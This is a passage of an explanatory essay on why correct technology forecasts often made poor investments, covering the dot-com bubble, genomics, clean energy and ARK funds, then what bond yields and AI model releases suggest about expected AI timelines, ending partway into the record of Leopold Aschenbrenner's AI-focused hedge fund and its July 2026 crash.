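Investors might have done better by holding their shares through the crash. Rekenthaler tested this in *Should You Buy and Hold an Artificial Intelligence Portfolio*. He imagined splitting $10,000 equally among the 23 companies from the Dow Jones Internet Index that were already trading in March 1999, and holding them until February 2024. If another company bought one of them, the proceeds went into the whole American stock market.

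The basket beat inflation but trailed the market. In a slightly larger group of 35 companies, 25 lost money and only Amazon returned more than ten times the investment. Rekenthaler calculated that a second Amazon would have put the basket ahead of the market. The purchase date was fairly favorable, a year before the peak.

The membership list dates from January 2001, so it leaves out companies that had already collapsed, which probably makes the result look better than it was. It also leaves out companies that buyers had already acquired at high prices, which has the opposite effect.

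A fund that kept updating its holdings did better. Total Real Returns shows that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100, the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies, returned 10.7% a year from March 1999 to August 2026, compared with 8.6% for an S&P 500 fund. Unlike Rekenthaler's fixed basket, the index could add Alphabet and Meta after they listed.

Investors who bought at the peak waited much longer to recover their losses. The broader Nasdaq index closed at a record 5,048 on 10 March 2000, fell 78% by October 2002 and did not pass its old record until April 2015, by which time most internet funds had long since closed. *S&P 500 vs. Equal-Weight*, a page of market data, lists a fall of 82.9% and a recovery time of 13 years for the Nasdaq-100.

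### Adding ".com" to a company's name

Some buyers weren't examining any forecast closely. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), the finance researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that changed to internet-related names during the boom. According to Rau's summary, in the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares rose about 74% more than they normally would have.

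A new name doesn't by itself bring in customers or profits. The rise could partly reflect a real change of strategy that the new name announced. But that explanation fits poorly, because the rise was about as large for companies that did little business on the internet as for those that did a lot.

After the crash, Rau and other colleagues studied companies that removed ".com" from their names. Their shares also rose, by about 64% more than normal over the 60 days around the announcement. Both results suggest that many investors were trading on the popularity of a label. This was a problem for someone with a careful forecast about the internet, because these investors had already pushed up the prices of the companies most obviously connected with it.

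### Hedge funds that sold in time

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that hedge funds did well from technology shares. The study followed 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly shareholding reports that large American investors must file. It chose the managers from lists published before 1998, so the sample did not favour funds that later succeeded. It defined technology shares as those of the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. Those shares quadrupled in price in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

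When the Nasdaq peaked, the hedge funds had 31% of their share portfolios in this group, compared with 21% for the market as a whole. The reports omit bets on falling prices, so the funds could also have been betting against technology. Brunnermeier and Nagel measured how the funds' monthly returns moved with technology shares and found no sign of large offsetting bets.

The managers sold their technology shares company by company. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company's shares in the quarter before its price peaked, 0.40% at the end of the quarter in which it peaked, and less after that. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings each quarter would have beaten comparable shares by about 4.5% over the following three months. Their holdings outside technology had no similar advantage.

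The study covers only 12 quarters, and luck would produce a gap of 4.5% or more between 5% and 10% of the time. Nobody could have copied the funds exactly, because the reports come out at least 45 days after the quarter ends. Still, the pattern fits managers who knew the shares were too expensive and expected other people to keep buying for a while. Anticipating that buying doesn't require a better forecast of the internet's growth.

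Acting on the same judgement too early could be ruinous. Tiger Management, run by Julian Robertson, refused to buy internet shares. Investors withdrew about a quarter of the assets in Tiger's Jaguar fund in the last three months of 1999, and Robertson announced in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, that the firm would close. Soros Fund Management also bet on a crash too early, in the spring of 1999, then raised its technology holdings from less than 20% of its share portfolio to about 60% in a single quarter. It too suffered withdrawals when prices fell, but it survived.

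Individual investors took the other side of many of these trades. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that when technology shares began to fall in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals bought faster than before.

### Genomics

In June 2000, when scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, President Bill Clinton predicted that it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Investors had already bid up the shares of gene-sequencing companies. The best known, Celera Genomics, was racing a publicly funded project to finish the genome and planned to sell access to its data.

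Sequencing then improved faster than almost anyone had expected. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, roughly the pace of progress in computer chips, it would have been about $66,000 in 2022.

Medical benefits came more slowly. Ten years after the announcement, the genome had produced few new cures for common diseases. But doctors now routinely choose some cancer drugs based on a tumour's genes, and in late 2023 British and American regulators approved the first treatment using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease. Clinton's forecast was therefore partly right, but anyone who expected results within a few years was much too early.

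Celera's shareholders gained little from this progress. In early March 2000 the company raised more than $900 million by selling new shares at $225 each. In 2011 the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics bought it for $8 a share, so investors who had bought the new shares and held them lost about 96%. An S&P 500 fund roughly broke even from the start of 2000 to the end of 2010. The most important cause was that Celera could not keep the value it helped to create, because the public project gave away the information that was Celera's main product.

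Human Genome Sciences, another favourite of 2000, shows that a successful drug wasn't enough either. It used gene sequencing to find the target for Benlysta, the first new lupus treatment in half a century, which American regulators approved in 2011. The drug maker GSK bought the company the following year for $14.25 a share, a small fraction of its price in 2000.

Illumina, which listed in July 2000, came to dominate the market for sequencing machines. By 2021 its shares had risen more than fiftyfold from their offering price, but they then fell steeply. A forecast that sequencing would become cheap was useful only to investors who also realised that the machines would be worth more than the data. Illumina wasn't an obvious choice in 2000, because it acquired its most important sequencing technology only in 2007, by buying another company.

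ARK Invest, an American firm run by Cathie Wood, opened its Genomic Revolution ETF in October 2014, when sequencing was already cheap. The fund gained more than 300% over 2019 and 2020, then lost about 34% in 2021 and another 54% in 2022, according to Morningstar's *These 15 Funds Cost Investors Billions Over the Past Decade*. An investor who held it from the start of 2019 to the end of 2022 gained more than 20%, while an S&P 500 fund gained 64%. An investor who bought at the start of 2021 lost about 70% in two years, while the S&P 500 fund gained 5%.

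Many investors bought late. Morningstar estimates that the fund lost its investors $4.5 billion in total over the ten years to the end of 2025, although anyone who had held it since its launch had made a profit.

The fund has since recovered some ground, rising 59.5% in 2026 by 2 December, according to Total Real Returns. That lifted its return since launch to 7.8% a year, from about 4% a year at the end of 2025. The fund still trailed an S&P 500 fund, which returned 14% a year from the same starting date to August 2026, and it remained 59% below its January 2021 peak. The CRISPR approval came while the fund was far below that peak, so a medical success its supporters had hoped for did not save investors who had paid too much from losses.

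### Clean energy

Clean energy is the clearest case of a correct forecast that made for a poor investment. In 2007 John Doerr, a leading venture capitalist, told an audience that green technology could be the biggest economic opportunity of the century. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young private companies and hope to sell them at a large profit within several years.

Solar power grew far faster than official forecasters expected. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes yearly scenarios for the world's energy supply. For many years its central scenarios showed annual additions of solar capacity levelling off, but actual additions kept rising. World solar capacity was about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2008, about 100 four years later, 1,000 in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2024.

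The venture capitalists still lost money. In *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2016), Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and Francis O'Sullivan combined the results of hundreds of investments. Venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half of it. Medical technology and software start-ups gave better returns for the risk. Within clean energy, companies that developed new materials, chemicals, processes or hardware had the worst results and used the most money.

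Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons. These companies took longer to develop than venture funds could wait. They often needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories before their technology was ready. They sold electricity, fuel or panels in markets where buyers care mostly about price, so margins were thin. The big energy and industrial companies that might have bought them were unwilling to pay for uncertain growth.

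The fall in panel prices that made solar power spread so quickly also ruined Solyndra, a Californian start-up. Its tube-shaped panels avoided the need for refined silicon, which was scarce and expensive around 2008. Then silicon became cheap, and panel prices fell from about $4 per watt in 2008 to less than $1 by 2012. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, still owing the US government most of a $535 million loan.

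Picking the market leader didn't help much. Germany's Q-Cells, the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008, filed for insolvency in April 2012. China's Suntech had become the largest panel maker, but its main subsidiary went bankrupt in March 2013.

Listed shares followed the same pattern. The iShares Global Clean Energy ETF opened in June 2008 and had lost more than four fifths of its value by late 2012, while an S&P 500 fund gained 9% over the five years from 2008 to 2012. The ETF more than doubled in 2020, when low interest rates and promises of government support brought investors back. It then lost more than half its value between January 2021 and the end of 2024, while world solar capacity more than doubled.

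High share prices in 2008 caused some of the losses, just as high prices had for internet funds. But competition would have hurt even investors who bought at a reasonable price, because the gains went to buyers of panels and electricity. The financial crisis and cuts to European subsidies also hurt the companies, and their effects are hard to separate from that of cheaper panels. Someone who had forecast both solar's growth and the fall in panel prices would have had good reason to avoid the manufacturers.

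### ARK Innovation

ARK's main fund, the ARK Innovation ETF, invests across several technologies, including artificial intelligence, robotics, batteries and gene sequencing. Unlike most managers of thematic funds, ARK publishes price targets, so outsiders can check some of the forecasts behind the fund.

ARK's best-known targets are for the electric-car maker Tesla. In 2018 ARK predicted that the shares would reach $4,000 within five years, or $800 after a later share split. They passed that level in January 2021, two years early. In March 2021 ARK set a target of $3,000 for 2025, with a 25% chance of a price below $1,500 and a 25% chance of one above $4,000. After another split, those three figures became $1,000, $500 and $1,333. Tesla ended 2025 at around $450, below ARK's low case.

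Tesla's shares had still roughly doubled since the second forecast, at least matching the market, so buying them turned out well even though the target was badly wrong. ARK's target for Zoom, the video-call company, was also badly wrong, and the shares were a poor investment. In 2022, when they cost a little over $100, ARK predicted about $1,500 for 2026, but they spent all of 2025 below $100.

The broader forecasts held up better than forecasts for individual companies. Global sales of electric cars rose from about 3 million in 2020 to about 17 million in 2024, and AI improved faster than most people expected. The next table uses yearly returns from Total Real Returns.

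| Period | ARK Innovation | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | +571% | +104% |
| 2021–2022 | −75% | +5% |
| 2023–2025 | +146% | +86% |
| 2026, to 12 August | +6% | +14% |
| From launch in October 2014 to 12 August 2026 | +337% | +366% |

The fund and the market ended up close together, but the fund fell 81% between February 2021 and December 2022, while the S&P 500 fund's worst fall was 34%. An investor could therefore have had a slightly better return with much less risk by holding the S&P 500 fund. The gap widened in the autumn of 2026. By 27 November, ARK Innovation had lost 13.5% for the year after inflation, according to Total Real Returns. American shares as a whole were up 6.2% before inflation on 25 November, according to Total Real Returns' *USSTOCKS*.

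ARK Innovation returned 303% over the ten years to the end of 2025, slightly more than the S&P 500 fund's 295%, but Morningstar estimates that ARK Innovation's investors lost $5.0 billion over the same period. Investors added $14.1 billion in 2020 and 2021, mostly too late to benefit from the gain of about 152% in 2020 but before much of the losses of 23% in 2021 and 67% in 2022. A dollar invested at the start of 2021 was worth about 62 cents five years later. Morningstar's estimate of the loss was $7.0 billion a year earlier, and it fell because the fund rose by more than a third in 2025.

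ARK blamed the fall on a market that had turned against innovation. Greengold (2022), in *ARKK's Claims of an Anti-Innovation Market Ring Hollow*, points out that the fund lost 44.3% in the year to 14 January 2022, while the Nasdaq gained 14.3%. Rising interest rates hurt companies whose profits were expected far in the future later in 2022, but much of the fall had already happened. ARK's choice of companies and the prices it paid for them better explain the fall.

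The fund also missed part of the AI boom because of the companies it chose, even though ARK had been forecasting the growth of AI for years. It sold its remaining shares in the chipmaker Nvidia in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, and Nvidia's share price more than tripled that year. Other ARK funds kept some Nvidia shares, and the fund itself still beat the market with gains of 68% in 2023 and 35% in 2025.

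### How famous cases mislead

Journalists and researchers return to these four cases because the losses were spectacular. A fund that bet on a technology and then trailed the market by 1% a year, or closed quietly, would get little attention. The four cases therefore can't show how often investors lose money on correct forecasts. Goldfarb and Kirsch's list of 58 innovations helps correct for this because it includes less dramatic cases.

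The cases are not independent either. Gilder's companies, the internet funds and Celera all peaked within a few weeks of each other in early 2000. Both ARK funds and the clean-energy ETF peaked in January or February 2021. Two general booms in expensive growth shares therefore explain much of what looks like separate disappointments in several technologies.

The causes are also easier to name afterwards than to prove. Global Crossing had too much debt, too little demand, too many competitors and an expensive share price, and we can't rerun its history to separate their effects. Comparisons in which only one factor differs are more convincing. The two Munder NetNet rows differ only in purchase date, which is strong evidence that the price paid caused the poor result. No such comparison exists for Solyndra, so the claim that cheap silicon caused its failure rests on a plausible account of how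 its business worked.

Hindsight can also make a sound decision look foolish. If technology shares had crashed in September 1999 instead of March 2000, Tiger's refusal to buy them would have looked wise and Soros's large purchases reckless, although neither firm's forecast would have been any better or worse. The end date matters just as much. ARK's genomics fund had returned about 4% a year by the end of 2025, and nearly twice that eleven months later.

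## What bond prices say about AI timelines

A share price depends on both a company's future profits and the return investors require, which makes it hard to read as a forecast. A government bond promises fixed payments, so its price depends mainly on how much investors value money later compared with money now. Several economists have therefore used bond prices to infer investors' expectations about transformative AI. They disagree about whether faster AI should push bond prices up or down.

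A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until repayment. When the price falls, the yield rises. The US government also sells bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is the most direct measure of the real interest rate.

### Why short timelines should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that people who expect either great wealth or extinction have little reason to save. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract the remaining money. The formula is

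r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to a rising path, and δ is the yearly probability of extinction. (Chow and colleagues count δ as part of ρ.)

If ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the real interest rate is 3% with growth of 2% and no extinction risk. It would be 31% if everyone knew that growth was about to jump to 30%, or 8% with growth of 2% and a 5% yearly risk of extinction. Real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used.

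In another version of the model, the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. When the AI arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The table shows the effect on the 30-year real interest rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
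| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% increases the predicted rate in the 45% case only from 5.8% to 6.3%. An investor who trusts the model therefore needs to predict when AI will arrive, but not whether it will go well.

Chow and colleagues concluded from the real interest rate at the end of 2022, which was 1.6%, that the market saw almost no chance of transformative AI within ten years. The conclusion is strongest for the shortest timelines, because nothing else moves real rates by 13 percentage points. It is much weaker for a 10% or 20% chance by 2043. The model predicts a real rate of 2.8% without AI, more than a point above the actual rate, so it can't detect an effect of half a point or one point.

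Some evidence supports the link between growth and rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so the data contain few independent cases. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, added professional forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates rise when forecasters expect faster growth. Several earlier studies, using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative link. None of the data include growth near 30%.

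There is even less evidence on extinction, because nobody has measured how that risk changed over time, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Individuals seem to invest less when they expect shorter lives, but that is weak evidence about how extinction risk affects government bond prices.

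### What the trade has paid

Chow and colleagues suggested two ways for people with short timelines to act on the disagreement. The first is to borrow at a low fixed rate and spend the money now, for example on charitable projects. The second is to sell long-dated government bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later. If real rates rise in the meantime, the bonds get cheaper and the seller keeps the difference.

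Long-dated bonds suit this trade because their prices are most sensitive to interest rates. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when rates rise by one point. Chow and colleagues named a fund of long-dated TIPS with a duration of 20 years, which would lose about 60% if rates rose three points.

Real rates have risen since, though by less than that. The average yield on 30-year inflation-linked Treasuries was 1.42% in January 2023 and 2.73% in May 2026, according to the official FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. At an auction in August 2026, the government paid a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Enna (2026), *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*.

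An investor who sold $100 of new 30-year TIPS short in January 2023 and kept the cash in an account that only matched inflation could have bought the bonds back for about $75 in May 2026. The investor would also have owed the bonds' lender about $5 in interest payments, leaving a profit of about $20 in January 2023 dollars. The table repeats this calculation for other dates. The calculation leaves out trading costs and the fee for borrowing the bonds, and the profits would be larger if the cash had earned more than inflation.

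| Sold short | Bought back | Real yield at sale | Real yield at purchase | Profit per $100 sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | December 2023 | 1.42% | 1.95% | +$10 |
| January 2023 | May 2026 | 1.42% | 2.73% | +$20 |
| January 2023 | August 2026 | 1.42% | 2.97% | +$23 |
| October 2023 | December 2023 | 2.48% | 1.95% | −$12 |
| October 2023 | May 2026 | 2.48% | 2.73% | −$2 |

The trade was probably worth about the same in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) gives the 10-year real yield on 16 November as 2.92%, and 30-year yields are usually a little higher than 10-year ones. At a 30-year yield of 3%, the position from January 2023 would show a profit of about $23. Someone who sold on the last day of 2022 instead, at 1.6%, would have made about $4 less.

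The two October rows show how easily a bet can lose money even when its direction is right. Real yields were higher in May 2026 than in October 2023, but a short seller would have owed more in interest on the bonds than they gained from the fall in price. Someone who shorted $500 of bonds with $100 of their own money in October 2023 would have lost about $60 within two months. An S&P 500 fund more than doubled before inflation between the start of 2023 and mid-August 2026, so people who expected fast AI progress would have done much better with ordinary shares, though they could have held shares and shorted bonds at the same time.

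The profit is weak evidence that the theory is right. Chow and colleagues themselves attributed the rise in real rates of about two points during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) finds that the rise in 10-year yields since late February 2026 came mostly from real yields rather than expected inflation. But heavy government borrowing or tighter central-bank policy would also raise real yields, as would building data centres, to which Halperin attributes part of the rise. As late as March 2026, the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* covered why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

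If AI had caused the entire rise in real yields of about 1.5 percentage points since January 2023, the model would imply roughly a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But a real yield of 3% is also close to the 2.8% that the model predicts for a world without transformative AI. We can't tell from the yield alone which explanation is right, because nobody can observe what it would have been without AI.

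### Whether anyone can collect

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* raises the common objection that a bet on higher interest rates locks money away until the investor is either dead or too rich to care about it. On this view, a shrewd investor with short timelines would spend more instead. Moving world interest rates would take something like tens of millions of people doing the same, so rates could stay low even if transformative AI were close.

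Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this. The short seller only has to wait for other investors to start expecting transformative AI, not for it to arrive. The bet fails if AI goes from unremarkable to catastrophic before investors react. They consider that unlikely, because it would require both a very sudden leap in AI and very inattentive investors.

The value of a bet on higher interest rates depends on how long before a growth takeoff or extinction it pays out. Suppose it pays $10,000. If the money comes five years before growth takes off, the investor can spend it while still on an ordinary income, and it's worth the full $10,000. If it comes once everyone is ten times richer, it's worth about as much as $1,000 today, under the standard assumption about how much people value extra money (γ = 1). If it comes on the eve of extinction, it's worth almost nothing. The trade since January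 2023 paid well before any such event, so the claim that nobody can profit is too strong.

Borrowing to spend doesn't depend on the gap. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at a real rate of 0%. This person expects to repay only $5 on average, and would want to borrow at any rate below 100%. In practice, few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate, and a borrower who survives still owes the debt.

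The objection is more serious for the claim that low rates are evidence of long timelines. Prices reflect a belief only if people who hold it control enough money and have a reason to trade. One reader replied to the original post that professional traders had no estimate of the probability of transformative AI. Others answered that the potential profit gives traders every reason to form one. Another commenter pointed out that a trading firm such as Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. A bond fund manager whose clients judge results every quarter has little to gain from a 2040 forecast, however good. The 30-year yield is therefore a poor guide to what investors think about AI in the 2040s, but a better guide to what they expect over the next few years.

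### Bond yields around AI releases

Too many things affect the level of interest rates to isolate AI's effect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how bond yields changed around the release dates of new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

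If the formula above describes investors, yields should rise when a release makes fast AI progress seem more likely. Average yields on US government bonds instead fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

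Andrews and Farboodi then separated the releases that brought good news about AI progress from those that disappointed. They used a question on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, about when a single AI system would first pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell markedly around the releases that moved the forecast earlier, but did not change significantly around the rest.

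Thirty events in three busy years could easily produce a pattern by chance, so the study tested for this in two ways. The first test picked 5,000 random sets of dates, with as many in each year as there were actual releases, and checked how often yields changed as much around those dates as around the real ones. The second kept the real release dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table gives the probability of a result at least as strong if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

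| Releases | Trading days on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 4% | 8% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13% | 15% |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 15 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 30 | 4% | 12% |
| 13 with later forecasts | 15 | 98% | 100% |
| 13 with later forecasts | 30 | 74% | 100% |

The result is fairly strong over the shorter period and uncertain over the longer one. Leaving out any single release made little difference, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic released models four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Leaving out two or three could make the result statistically insignificant, but its direction stayed the same. Controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and news sentiment didn't remove the effect at longer maturities.

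There are still reasons for caution. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so a typical trading day that year fell inside the 30-day windows of about four releases. The study separates their effects only by assuming that each release has the same effect and that the effects add up. The Metaculus forecasts also cover the weeks both before and after each release, so other news that moved both the forecasts and the bonds would look like an effect of the release.

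The sizes of these falls are also hard to reconcile with the overall change in yields. Thirty falls of a tenth of a percentage point add up to three points, but the 30-year real yield rose from 1.60% in November 2022 to 2.58% in December 2025, according to FRED. If the releases did lower yields by that much, other forces must have raised them by about four points in the same three years.

Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently around the releases, so share prices don't support either view, even though good news about AI would presumably show up there first.

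### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Under the basic formula, the result implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction, each time a better model appeared. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that each release would have had to cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each would have had to cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points, or 2.9 points in total.

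Neither is believable. The first would wipe out most of the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues treat as normal. The second requires investors in 2022 to have put the risk of an extreme outcome at 2.9% a year or more. With ρ = 1% and growth of 1.8%, the real rate would then have been at least 5.7%, but it was 1.6%.

The study also tested the second explanation, extinction risk. Both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would be worthless if humanity went extinct, so a change in the chance of extinction should change both prices by the same proportion. But around the releases, ordinary long-dated bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones. Extinction risk therefore can't be the whole explanation, and investors may also have been expecting lower long-run inflation.

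Uncertainty is another candidate. Extra uncertainty about the future makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. When growth is uncertain, the formula loses a term:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ² × variance

Suppose AI raises expected growth from 2% to 5% and the standard deviation of growth, the typical size of a surprise, from 2 points to 20. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the real rate rises from 3% to 4%. With γ = 2, it falls from 4.9% to 3%. Both values of γ are within the range economists use, so the same forecast can raise or lower rates depending on how much people dislike risk. But in Andrews and Farboodi's calculations, a change in uncertainty explained very little of what happened around the releases.

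Other explanations do not assume that everyone shares the gains. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, a 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, models an economy in which AI takes over most human work. In its main results, reprinted on Marginal Revolution, annual growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that shareholders earn over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. As Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism, AI's gains go to people who own risky assets, while the wages of those who mainly hold safe bonds may lose value. These bondholders expect to be poorer, so they save more and accept a lower rate.

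In 2023, Chow and colleagues thought unequal gains were a minor problem. They argued that prices reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so a small group that expected to become very rich would still push rates up by saving less. Maresca's result depends on the newly rich holding shares while other people set bond prices. Neither side has settled the empirical question of which assumption is closer to the truth.

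Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. It assumed that each household's share of the AI workforce would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived, which gives people a strong reason to save now. In the model, interest rates rise substantially before AI arrives, even though one might expect the extra saving to lower them.

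MIT economist Ricardo Caballero has a simpler version of the argument from inequality. Rich households save a larger share of their wealth than others do, so when an AI boom makes them richer, their extra savings push interest rates down. Unlike Maresca's version, this one doesn't require anyone to become poorer.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer an explanation based on the government's finances rather than saving. Faster growth would bring in more taxes, so the US government could repay its debts more easily and investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi checked this against the price of insurance on US government debt, which barely moved around the releases. Yields on corporate bonds also fell around the 17 good-news releases, which is hard to explain by the government's finances alone. The insurance test isn't conclusive, though, because the insurance pays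 out only for a default, and a government in trouble is more likely to let inflation erode its debts than to default.

Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that open models spread the gains to many people, as Chow and colleagues assume, while closed models leave the gains with a few owners, as Maresca assumes. This explanation is a guess based on few releases. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, to their analysis, their overall results stayed similar.

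Some theories predict that AI-driven growth would not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". The economist Philip Trammell has shown that if growth brings new products to want, extra money can stay as valuable as before, so people would have no reason to save less. The same holds if people care only about being richer than their neighbours and everyone gets richer together. Chow and colleagues accept both cases in theory, though extinction risk would still raise rates.

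| What faster AI progress does | Effect on long-term real rates | Account |
|---|---|---|
| People expect to be richer, so they save less | Up | Chow and colleagues |
| People fear extinction, so they save less | Up | Chow and colleagues |
| Companies borrow more to invest in AI | Up | Andrews and Farboodi |
| Growth becomes harder to predict | Down | Chow and colleagues |
| Shareholders gain, and bondholders fear for their wages | Down | Marginal Revolution |
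| The rich gain most and save most of it | Down | Andrews and Farboodi |
| The government can repay its debts more easily | Down | Andrews and Farboodi |
| People spend their gains on new products | None | Chow and colleagues |

Several of these effects could operate at once, and their balance could change over time. Economists have drawn opposite conclusions from the same bond data. When Andrews and Farboodi first published their results, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question "No", since falling yields suggested lower expected growth. The 2026 version of their paper concludes that investors do take the possibility seriously, because AI releases move the bond market, which has no direct connection with AI.

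The dispute matters for anyone who wants to trade on an AI timeline. An investor who shorted bonds in January 2023 and held the position made money, but one who knew all 30 release dates in advance and shorted bonds only around those dates, as the basic formula recommends, would on average have lost money. An investor can't tell from a correct timeline alone whether to buy or sell bonds.

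## The record of investors who traded on AI timelines

Bond prices combine the views of millions of people, most of whom have no AI timeline, but a few investors have traded openly on theirs. Leopold Aschenbrenner did so on by far the largest scale. His fund, Situational Awareness, multiplied its investors' money more than fivefold in the first half of 2026 and lost two thirds of it in July. Most of his AI forecasts whose dates have passed were roughly right. The loss came from how the fund bet on them, mainly from its borrowing.

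### From an essay to a fund

Aschenbrenner worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. That June he published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He reached that date by extending three trends: growth in computing power, better algorithms, and progress in turning chatbots into agents that work on their own. He expected AI to then take over AI research and speed up its own development, leading to superintelligence by the end of the decade.

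If this forecast was right, AI companies would need enormous quantities of chips, memory, electricity and data-centre space to keep building larger models, so Aschenbrenner's fund invested in their suppliers. Stanciuc lists CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, the memory makers SK Hynix and SanDisk, the power supplier Bloom Energy, and cryptocurrency miners that had switched to AI. According to The Free Press, the fund also shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit because Aschenbrenner expected AI to replace their products. In early 2025 it bought a stake in Anthropic, which became its largest unlisted holding.

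Reports of the fund's starting capital differ. Stanciuc reports roughly $225 million in backing, while Faisal (2026) reports just over $100 million at the launch in November 2024 in *AI Is Now Building Itself*. Both could be right if the money arrived in stages. The fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025, when Goldman (2025) profiled its founder in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, and more than $4 billion by the start of 2026.

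*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun 2026) puts the returns of Aschenbrenner's fund at 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, and at 439% in 2026 before the crash. The fund later told investors that it had lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year. Those numbers imply a first-half gain of 439% (1.885/0.35 = 5.39), which matches Varun's figure.

The table uses these figures to show what $100 became for investors who joined at different times. The June row also uses the 270% gain for the first five months of 2026 that The Free Press quotes from the Wall Street Journal, which implies a gain of about 46% in June.

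| Joined at the start of | Worth at end of June 2026 | Worth at end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $1,866 | $653 |
| October 2025 | $840 | $294 |
| January 2026 | $539 | $189 |
| June 2026 | $146 | $51 |
| July 2026 | $100 | $35 |

Among investors backing the same forecast, those who joined in 2025 did extremely well despite the crash, while those who joined in the summer of 2026 lost about half their money or more.

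### The July crash

Shares in AI suppliers peaked around the end of June 2026, then fell as investors began to doubt that the spending on data centres would pay off. AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner told the fund's investors on 24 July that the fall was a buying opportunity. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that he told them about the 439% return the same day and invited them to add money by 1 August.

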